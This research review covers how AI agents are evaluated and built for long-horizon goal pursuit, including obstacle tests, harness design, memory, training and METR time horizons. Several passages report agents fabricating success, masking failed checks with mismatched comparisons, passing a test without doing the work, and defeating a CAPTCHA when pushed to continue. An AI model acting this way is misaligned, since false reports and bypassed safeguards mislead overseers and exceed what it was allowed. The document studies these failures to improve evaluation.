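Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all their ability. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost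 perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its skills predicted. Longer conversations do not fully explain the shortfall, because Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models managed the whole task themselves.

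All eight models are now old, so the scores do not describe current agents. The team also left out models that reason at length before acting, which often invented the results of their actions. The method remains useful, but it assumes that models try harder on small tests than on large tasks. If a model also holds back on the small tests, the evaluator will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also requires a task that divides into skills the evaluator can test separately. That is feasible for drafting and filing court papers, but much harder for deciding when to ring a client.

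Both measures concern a goal the evaluator named, so neither shows which goals a system would choose for itself. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, people who set their own practice goals typically learned broadly and made steady progress, while some models found ways to collect reward without learning much. An agent could use its full ability on an assigned goal and still choose poor sub-goals when an employer leaves that choice to it.

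### Mistaken beliefs and missing goals

An agent can also pursue the right goal on the basis of a false belief, like a lawyer who hurries to the wrong courthouse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the maze study described earlier, tried to detect this by examining the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to how well the model moved, which suggests that it was not just repeating familiar patterns of moves. It performed worse in mazes that were larger or had more walls.

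The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were about 70% to 75% accurate, and they placed the agent and the goal near their true positions more reliably than they placed the walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many moves that looked like failures to pursue the goal may therefore have resulted from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze.

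This evidence is suggestive, but a probe can find information that the model does not use. The agent's moves also fit the reconstructed mazes slightly less well overall than the real ones, and altering the network's internal activity changed the agent's choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once. The result with the useless key is clearer because it can be explained without assuming that the agent misread the maze. The agent collected the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

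An evaluator can check an agent's beliefs with less effort, and without access to the model's internal activity, by asking it to describe the situation before it acts and comparing its answer with the facts. The answer may not reflect what drives the agent's behaviour, but if the agent names the wrong courthouse and then goes there, its action is at least consistent with the belief it stated.

### The obstacle test

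The most practical test for an employer is to disturb the work and see whether the agent still pursues the outcome. The evaluator should write down the intended outcome and the permitted means beforehand, and also run the same work undisturbed for comparison. These are some ways to do it in the lawyer's office:

| Disturbance | Behaviour that supports goal pursuit | Another possible explanation |
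|---|---|---|
| The court's filing website stops working | The agent files the papers by another permitted route | A fixed routine tries each tool in turn |
| The client rejects the settlement | The agent stops drafting and finds out what the client now wants | The agent follows the latest message, whatever it is |
| An urgent request arrives in another case | The agent deals with it, then returns to the first case unprompted | The harness restarts unfinished work automatically |
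| No permitted route remains | The agent reports this and explains what it tried | The agent gives up whenever work becomes difficult |

Fixed routines are the main source of false positives. An agent that repeats a failed command will look persistent if the fault happens to clear, and stubborn if it does not. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by deciding in advance what each situation requires. In some runs, the original tool will work again if the agent retries. In others, that tool stays blocked and the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the rest, nothing works, so the agent should stop and alert someone. A routine that only retries can pass only the first kind of run.

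When the researchers added tool failures to customer-service and software tasks, success rates fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. The conditions were harsh, with each tool call having a 40% chance of an added fault until the run reached its fault limit, and the models were open ones that have since been surpassed. The researchers also could not properly score runs that had no chance of success, because the original benchmarks gave no credit for stopping. An employer's own test should give that credit, or it will favour agents that never stop, even when they cannot complete the task.

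*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) sorts agents' responses to a broken tool into four types: switching to the proper substitute, using another tool for a different action, retrying, and refusing. Gemini 3 Pro chose the substitute more than 77% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less than 45% of the time. GPT-4o tended to take a different action instead, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to retry. Recording the type of response is more informative than recording only whether the agent completed the task.

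An agent's change of tactics can also be superficial. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which trains agents to work through typed commands, includes grading instructions that distinguish a mechanical loop, where the agent repeats the same command after an error, from a rigid strategy, where it changes the details but keeps the same failing approach. For example, an agent with a rigid strategy might try one file name after another, always in the wrong folder. Under these instructions, an agent lacks persistence only if it voluntarily abandons unfinished work, so one that complains about the difficulty and then tries something else still passes.

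An agent can also fail a task while still pursuing the goal. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks that had faulty tools but could still be solved. The best model solved 51%, and GPT-5.4 solved 45%. Hints about how to recover led to success on many of the failed tasks, while extra computation helped less. Those agents evidently had some of the skills to finish but had not worked out what was wrong. Their failures are poor evidence that they had stopped pursuing the goal, so an evaluator should repeat a failed test with a hint before concluding that an agent gave up.

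An agent may also have learned to recover from particular faults without becoming more persistent in general. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to handle faults in retail customer service. Without extra guidance during the test, its success under faults rose by 6.3 points on new retail tasks, but only 2.7 on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of software tools. An evaluator should include obstacles that developers are unlikely to have trained for, such as a colleague who answers a different question from the one the agent asked.

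When an agent reports success, the evaluator also needs to check the outcome itself. If the agent says it filed court papers, for example, the evaluator can ask the court whether it received them. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes 30 multi-step tasks in which tools were deliberately broken but the task could still be finished another way. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, and in 6% to 26% of the runs with faults they confidently reported a result they had never obtained. An evaluator who read only the final message would count those runs as persistent pursuit of the goal.

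Interrupting an agent tests whether it can keep or revise a goal partway through a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) compares how six models performed on website tasks with and without interruptions, in which users added to, revised or withdrew their request. Even capable agents often carried on with assumptions that no longer held, or gave answers that did not fit the new request. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) requires a navigating agent to complete an inserted task and then resume the original one from wherever the interruption has left it.

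Passing such tests shows that an agent can recover a goal over minutes or hours, but it does not rule out goal drift, which may appear only over much longer runs.

### Whether agency belongs to the system

The tests so far treat goal pursuit as a matter of degree. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) rejects the underlying assumption that agency is a quantity inside a system. It draws on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to one another and sometimes to machines, and that it can change with the observer and the setting. It cites a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. On this view, it makes no sense to claim that AI systems are becoming "more agentic", because there is nothing inside them to increase. This goes further than Mumford, who thinks that agency develops among other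 people but still belongs to the individual.

Timaite and Castelle also worry that a company that persuades the public its product is an agent may find it easier to hold the product responsible for harm. They propose that regulators ask under what conditions society should license a system to act, which they call social licensing. Their worry about blame is a good reason not to assume that a high score on any of these tests shifts responsibility from the employer or developer to the software.

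Their argument does less damage to the tests themselves. Whether the court received the papers after its website failed does not depend on whether people regard the system as an agent. But social standing does affect what an agent can achieve. The same agent might get past an obstacle in a firm where colleagues answer its emails and fail in one where they ignore them. A test result therefore partly reflects the workplace where the test was run, so an employer should repeat the test with its own staff and permissions.

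Chai and Railton do place agency in the system, but as a profile of the seven capacities described earlier instead of a single quantity. In their example, a sponge larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef, while a current carries a grain of sand along the same path. Only the larva uses its own resources and outside information to get there. An evaluator can test for learning, one of the seven capacities, by presenting the same obstacle a week later and checking whether the agent goes straight to the solution it found before.

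Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, objects to defining agency as a list of parts such as memory, planning and tools, because a system can have them all and still behave without direction. He argues that agency depends on how these parts organise behaviour over time, including whether the system acts at all. His example is a personal assistant that notices a critical warning from a system at work, some family messages about a school event and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. Without being told to start, it has to decide which to raise now, which can wait and which to leave alone.

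Ferreira's theory is untested, but it exposes a gap in the obstacle test, which begins with a task already assigned. Much of a lawyer's work begins with noticing a problem, such as that the court has moved a hearing to a day when a witness is abroad. An evaluator can test whether an agent notices such problems by giving it ongoing responsibility for a case and including a few of them in the ordinary correspondence it receives over a week. The evaluator would then count the problems the agent missed and the times it interrupted someone unnecessarily.

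## How an AI system is given agency

The agent loop keeps a model working only while its program runs and its history fits in the context window. A job lasts longer than that, so builders add parts to the harness that save the work and determine what happens next. Builders can also train the model to keep working for longer.

### The goal and the plan

A builder has to decide where to store an agent's goal. If the goal is only at the start of a growing history, part of it, such as a formatting requirement, may be lost when the harness summarises that history. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for everyday requests, such as researching a topic on the web and turning the results into slides. The harness stores the original request separately from the history, divides the work into at most six subtasks, and compares the finished product with the request.

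The builder also chooses how far ahead the agent plans. A full plan uses less computing and gives a person something to approve, but it can fail as soon as circumstances change. An agent that decides one step at a time copes better with surprises, though its steps may not lead to the goal. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that the right choice depends mainly on how predictable the work is. In one experiment they cover, agents planned data tasks in full and replanned only when necessary. They were as accurate as agents that reconsidered at every step, and used between a third and a half as many tokens. That approach would suit filing court papers better than negotiating a family dispute, which is less predictable.

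Planning takes time and doesn't always help. On 104 everyday tasks, Zheng and colleagues' system scored 0.771 out of 1 with neither subtasks nor a final check. Adding subtasks raised the score to 0.804 and the average time from 28 to 38 minutes. But the version without subtasks or a final check beat the full system on 12 of the tasks.

### Tools

The messages that tools return often determine whether an agent can recover from a mistake. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) compared the same models in different harnesses. In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and in both harnesses it gave the image editor a command that never finished. The PI harness sets no time limit on commands, so the agent received no further messages and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline without a result. The openJiuwen harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported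 a timeout. The model then identified its mistake, which was that it had never told the editor to quit, and finished the task in 11 minutes. This success was partly luck, because the stuck command had already saved the image.

The design of a tool can also cause mistakes. In a third harness, OpenHands, Kimi K3 kept calling the editing tool without the text to insert. OpenHands ended 48 runs because the same failure kept repeating. The model avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for creating and editing files.

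### A record of the state of the work

An agent's history records what happened, so some of it may be out of date. In the trust case, the history would contain both the client's wish to settle and the decision, hundreds of messages later, to go to court. A builder can leave the model to work out which still holds, or have it keep a separate record of the current situation.

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that maintains such a record, called a belief state. It lists the relevant facts, the goal, and what the agent still has to find out and do. After each action, the model proposes an update, and a separate check looks for claims that the evidence does not support and for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed.

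The record also lets the harness detect an agent that is busy but getting nowhere. Over a window of recent steps, it calculates a health score:

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of open needs that stayed open throughout the window, S is the share of steps that made no progress, and R measures how often the same situation recurred. The system calculates the score separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses the lower result. Suppose every need stayed open (P = 1), four in five steps made no progress (S = 0.8) and the situation recurred half the time (R = 0.5). H is then 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If the score falls to a set threshold, the harness restricts what the agent does next, for example by forbidding an action the agent keeps repeating or by requiring new evidence.

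Luo and colleagues compared this system with an agent that saw its whole history and with four other ways of managing context, using the same model each time. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Work | Model | Whole history | Best other method | Belief state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 |
| Simulated household tasks | GLM-5.3 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
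| Diagnosing software failures | Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 |
| Diagnosing software failures | GLM-5.3 | 32.0 | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| Diagnosing patients | Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| Diagnosing patients | GLM-5.3 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 52.2 |

The belief state helped on every set of tasks, but on the software failures it used about five times as many tokens as the whole-history agent. The extra computing may explain some of the gain but probably not all of it, because removing the detection of stuck agents lowered the score by 4.9 points while reducing token use by only 9%. Compressing the history was less dependable, and one method scored 25 to 28 points below the whole-history agent on another set of tasks.

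### Memory across sessions

Information that has to outlast a session can be stored in files or a database, or added to the model's weights through further training. Chen and colleagues find that researchers mostly choose external storage. It can grow without limit and people can inspect it, whereas changing what a model has learned requires training it again.

Retrieval becomes less reliable as an agent's memory store fills with irrelevant sessions, and old facts interfere with new ones. In one test of facts that changed over time, seven memory systems averaged only 27.9% accuracy. Attackers can also plant harmful instructions in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation. Builders therefore need rules for adding and removing memories.

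An agent may store a fact correctly and still not act on it. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second agent that watches the first, keeps notes on requirements and failed attempts, and decides at each step whether to interrupt with a reminder. In one customer-service test, a passenger claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary member. Working alone, the first agent paid compensation because of the claim. When the second agent was running, it reminded the first to rely on the records.

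Reminders raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer service. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained only about 2.5 points on each. Opus also wrote all the reminders, so Sonnet may have benefited as much from a better model's advice as from memory. An adviser with no stored notes raised Sonnet's customer-service average to 60.8%, though it made the airline results worse. A small model lowered the scores of the agent it was reminding, and helped only after special training.

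### Review

An agent that checks its own work often repeats the misunderstanding that caused the error. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information, and sometimes make it worse. More capable models may not be better at correcting themselves. In one comparison of three models, the weakest corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest 16.7%, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to see.

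Li and colleagues examined 45 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in the openJiuwen harness. In 35 of them, the agent ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a games console chip whose video output matched a reference exactly. The agent fixed most of the errors, but made the rest disappear from its check by comparing frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the chip's output. When the harness prompted it to check again, it spent seven more turns using the same comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In a different harness, Kimi K3 fixed the fault and passed.

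A review therefore needs a standard that the worker did not invent. If a builder cannot supply an exact test, the reviewer can compare the product with the original request. In OneDayAgent, this kind of check raised the score from 0.771 to 0.804 without any subtasks, as much as planning did, and added only two minutes. Using both raised the score to 0.821 and took 54 minutes, so a builder who wants everyday work done quickly might use the check without planning.

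### A rule for stopping or asking

Without a stopping rule, an agent can quit halfway or continue when it should ask the user. Many harnesses respond to early quitting by telling the model to continue, which can cause a worse problem. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a web task that ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated visitors out. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two ended the run there, and the agent scored zero. The third sent two automatic messages telling the model to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and received full marks.

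Many employers would prefer the agent that scored zero. Li and colleagues recommend giving the model a way to report that a step needs a person, and making the harness act on that report. A builder also has to list the decisions that always need approval, such as accepting a settlement at a law firm, because a model may not recognise them.

### A ten-day campaign

In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) combine all these parts in a system built at Salesforce. They assume that everything will be interrupted at some point in a long enough job, including the context, the program and the attention of the person in charge, so nothing important may exist only in a model's context.

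The system has seven levels, each with its own time scale, from a tool call that takes seconds to a goal that takes a week or more. Each level has a short file that summarises the level below. Instructions pass down the levels, while summaries and problems pass up. The model that makes the main decisions, called the driver, never reads more than forty lines of any log. Other sessions read the rest and summarise it, citing the source file for each number.

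The driver works in "ticks", each a fresh session started by a clock. It reads the latest saved state, then the human's standing decisions, the plan, the open questions and the current experiments. It applies any rules it set in advance, such as when to abandon an experiment, then decides what to do and assigns work. Before it stops, it saves the new state and sets the time of its next tick. The harness prevents the session from ending until the driver has saved. If a session crashes, the next one can continue from the saved files.

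The cheapest model that could plausibly do the task tries it first, and a more capable model reviews the result. Work that fails review goes back with comments. If it fails again, it goes to a stronger model and eventually to the human. Once a stronger model has found a method that works, the driver gives that method to cheaper models as written instructions. An independent reviewer that has not seen the earlier conversation also checks plans before the agent spends computing time on them, and checks results before the agent claims success.

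Nijkamp and colleagues asked the agent to reproduce a published finding about how AI models learn by trial and error. The finding was that training can collapse if it relies on attempts made by too old a version of the model, and that a mathematical correction prevents this. The agent reproduced the finding at two model sizes in ten days, eight of them under the clock, with a human attending once a day. The driver ran 211 ticks and lost its context 47 times. It used 438 worker sessions, 403 of them on the routine model, and 2,215 of the 3,000 hours it was allowed on graphics processors. It escalated 25 matters to the human, who also had to make nine decisions reserved for a person.

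Some episodes show how the parts worked together. Three worker sessions had left a training process running at 958 seconds per step without finding out why it was slow. The driver wrote a ranked list of six possible explanations and sent new directions every half hour, and within one session the time fell to 180 seconds per step. The independent reviewer found a way to pass a planned test without doing the task, so the agent rebuilt the test. When a worker stopped while its job was still running and left a machine idle, every later worker received a rule against stopping early. After the same thing happened again, a change to the harness made it impossible.

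Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an "existence proof". It shows that such a system can keep working on a task for ten days, but one success does not establish how often it would succeed. There was no parallel run without the levels or the reviewer, so nobody can tell which parts were necessary. The task also suited the system, because the goal stayed fixed, the agent knew which result it was trying to reproduce, and measurements could show whether it had done so. A client who changed their mind would be a much harder test of the standing decisions, because the agent would have to notice which ones no longer applied.

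### Training a model for long work

A harness can restart a model that has stopped, and training can make the model less likely to stop. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) explains that this is difficult for long tasks because the score usually arrives only at the end, and common methods give every action in an attempt the same credit. A mistake in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the step that saved the attempt.

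If every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing from it. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail eight attempts in a row about 92% of the time (0.99⁸). Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by adding hints to the training environment, first suggesting actions and later giving more information about the state of the task, and then tested the models without hints. A small model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 23.6% on science experiments and tool use before training. The best ordinary training raised this to 43.9%, and training with hints raised it to 47.8%.

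The hints may also have made that model too ready to act. When users left out necessary information, it scored 34%, compared with 41% after ordinary training. A larger model trained by a different method improved on the same test, so the side effect is not consistent. Employers should still check for it in any agent that may need to ask for missing information.

Reinforcement learning suits work that a program can check, because it needs scores for a very large number of attempts. A program can run tests on software and check answers in mathematics. Having people score the work instead is expensive. Chen and colleagues describe an influential study that used 800,000 human judgements to improve mathematical reasoning by rewarding each correct step. Nobody can run a trust case thousands of times and ask the client a year later whether the lawyer did well. This may be one reason agents are better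 at programming than at jobs with vaguer aims.

Developers can also train a model to imitate long examples of completed tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes TerminalHorizon, a system that generates these examples automatically. One agent builds a task from real professional work, and another tries to solve it. If the materials already contain part of the solution, the system rebuilds the task so that the solver has to do that part. It then adds requirements that depend on earlier results. A stronger model's solutions to 1,535 such tasks provided 2,852 training examples, or trajectories, averaging 53 turns each.

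Training on these examples raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. Its score on a test of business automation also rose, from 5.5% to 17.2%, so the benefit extended beyond command-line work, though the model still failed most of those tasks. Another team, using the same starting model and harness but more than ten times as many examples, had reached 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That suggests long examples are unusually valuable, but the two sets of examples also came from different kinds of task.

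Zou and colleagues also gave the original and trained models 12 hours to combine several views of a scene into one three-dimensional reconstruction. The original model accepted its score on a measure it had made up and stopped after 12 minutes. The trained model left out one view at a time to find gaps in the reconstruction, revised its method, and finished with a hidden score 27% higher. This is only one case, but it shows a difference in persistence that came from training.

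### Planning with a world model

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that better training and harnesses will not be enough. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his company AMI. A world model predicts what will happen if an agent acts in a certain way. LeCun doubts that a system unable to foresee the consequences of its actions counts as an agent, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026). The article supports his view with an example in which researchers trained a language model on directions for New York taxi routes. The model produced sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour.

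Mumford suggested using LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, for planning. One part of the network converts an image into a compact description called a representation, and another predicts how an action will change that description. To plan, the system converts an image of the goal in the same way, tries many sequences of actions in simulation, and chooses the one predicted to end closest to the goal. Because it doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore irrelevant details such as moving shadows. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) found that this made little difference on short, easy tasks but helped on longer ones with more irrelevant variation.

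JEPA systems also struggle with long tasks, because small errors grow as each prediction builds on the last. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) reduced the problem by training a model to predict the result of several actions at once, which improved performance by 13% on average. *H-JEPA* (2026) uses several levels, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail, much as Nijkamp's levels summarise longer periods. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) cites a planner with several time scales that raised a real robot's success at picking up and placing objects from 0% to 70%.

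The same paper cites analyses in which long-range planning failed even when the system predicted the consequences of its actions perfectly. A system can foresee consequences and still fail to find a good sequence of actions. In *FF-JEPA* (2026), planners that aimed directly at an image of the final goal did worse the further away the goal was, while a system that learned intermediate goals from expert demonstrations performed consistently.

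These tests involve robots and simulated physical tasks. A task that is long for such a system, such as moving an object, would be brief for an employee, and the results don't show that JEPA could run a legal case. Language models with elaborate harnesses have the better record so far in office work. The two approaches can be combined. Chen and colleagues describe a phone-operating agent that uses a world model to forecast the next screen before it acts.

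### Whether persistence lies in the model or the harness

Nijkamp and colleagues argue that the ability to keep going without forgetting comes from the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) makes the broader claim that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. Li and colleagues' results support this. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 57% to 49% in the OpenHands harness but lost by 30% to 60% in PI. They ran each task once, so small differences could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a 38-point change in the gap between the models.

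The choice of model matters more when the models differ greatly in ability. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same harness raised success at software repairs from 49% to 73%. Depending on the harness, the older GPT-4o scored between 23% and 39%, while Opus 4 and 4.5 varied only between 73% and 78%. But the harness may not always matter less for better models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models in which more capable models gained less from a better harness on software repairs but more on open-ended programming, which is closer to most jobs.

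*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect on research tasks lasting two to twelve hours. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code gave more consistent results in their own developers' harnesses than in a shared one, but their best results and their ranking barely changed. An automatic scorer gave the agents feedback throughout these tasks, which may have made the harness less important. Consistency still matters to an employer, who usually gets one attempt at a piece of work.

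"Persistence" covers two abilities here. The first, resuming after a crash or a lost context, depends mostly on the harness, because it has to save the notes that the model will reread. The second, continuing to look for a better answer when it would be easy to stop, depends partly on the model, as the 12-minute and 12-hour reconstructions suggest. Even a well-designed harness would have trouble with a model that reports success too early, because it would save the false report and pass it to the next session.

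## How to measure the longest task an agent can finish

Nijkamp and colleagues' agent finished a ten-day research project, but one success does not show how often an agent can complete work of that length. To measure this, METR's researchers give an agent many tasks of different lengths and estimate its time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

### Timing people, then running agents

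The method starts with a set of tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files contains a script, take a person a few seconds. Converting data between formats, when the rules have to be worked out from examples, takes about an hour. Greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest task takes 30 hours.

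METR gets these times by hiring professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (√(2 × 8)), while the ordinary average is five.

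Each agent then attempts every task several times. METR currently uses six runs, according to its results and FAQ page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The researchers choose the harness beforehand by trying the model on a small, separate set of tasks. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task produces a graded score, such as how fast a program runs, the agent must reach a level that represents human performance to succeed. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work properly.

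The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's success to the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any value of b. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

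Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and b is 1. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs tasks for which t ÷ h is 0.25, since 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours. For 99%, t ÷ h has to be 1 ÷ 99, which gives about seven minutes. The same formula predicts these success rates:

| Time the task takes a human | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
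| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of four corresponds to b = 1. With a ratio of six, b would be about 0.77, and the 99% horizon in this example would fall from seven minutes to less than two. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because such small choices in the analysis would change them a lot. A few faulty tasks would also distort a 99% horizon far more than a 50% one. Measuring 99% horizons reliably would take many more tasks, most of them very short. An employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 will have to test for that reliability directly.

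The curve shows how success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. One possible explanation is a constant chance of failure for each unit of work, which would produce a broadly similar decline.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may consistently succeed on some and fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR reports that an agent built on GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 AI models. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that METR's kind of curve predicts,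 the figure would have been about 60%.

Asking an agent to try again may therefore be less useful than it sounds. But an employer who learns which kinds of work an agent can do, and gives it only those, may get much better results than the agent's horizon suggests.

### What an hour means

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work without supervision. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in an afternoon.

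An agent can also run for a long time on easy work. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a manager could divide the problems among a thousand people. METR is interested in work that is harder to split. In debugging a complicated system, for example, each repair may reveal another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

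METR's human times come from professionals who are seeing each task for the first time, whereas most employees already know their files, colleagues and past problems. In a small experiment with METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than expected from the maintainers' times.

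If that ratio held for longer tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two hours 24 minutes of work by an experienced employee. An employer who compares an agent's horizon with staff timesheets will therefore overestimate the agent. A lawyer who has known the siblings in the trust case for a year might draft their settlement in an hour, while an agency lawyer would spend the first day reading the file. The agency lawyer's time is the right one to compare with the horizon.

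### From 50 minutes to a working week

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR attributed most of the difference to the new tasks and to chance, so a horizon is meaningful only for a particular set of tasks.

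The new set soon became too easy to give a precise estimate. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of tasks that the model usually fails, which researchers need to find the point where its success rate falls to half. The set contained only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

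In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Cotra had raised that guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

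On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites an account in The Information that the longest tasks recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish now take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

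A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold at the original seven months. It is not clear that progress has sped up again during 2026, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, and in January METR had already found a doubling time of 89 days when it counted only models released since 2024.

If a working week is a 50% horizon, like METR's other headline figures, then the 80% horizon is probably between seven and ten hours, which is still a long task to hand over. But the human times for tasks this long are mostly estimates. Even in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that would take eight hours or more. Hiring several engineers to spend a week each on the same problem is expensive, and some of them would fail.

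### Work that requires judgment

The November update also covered work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks are relevant to whether AI can take over AI research, because researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running.

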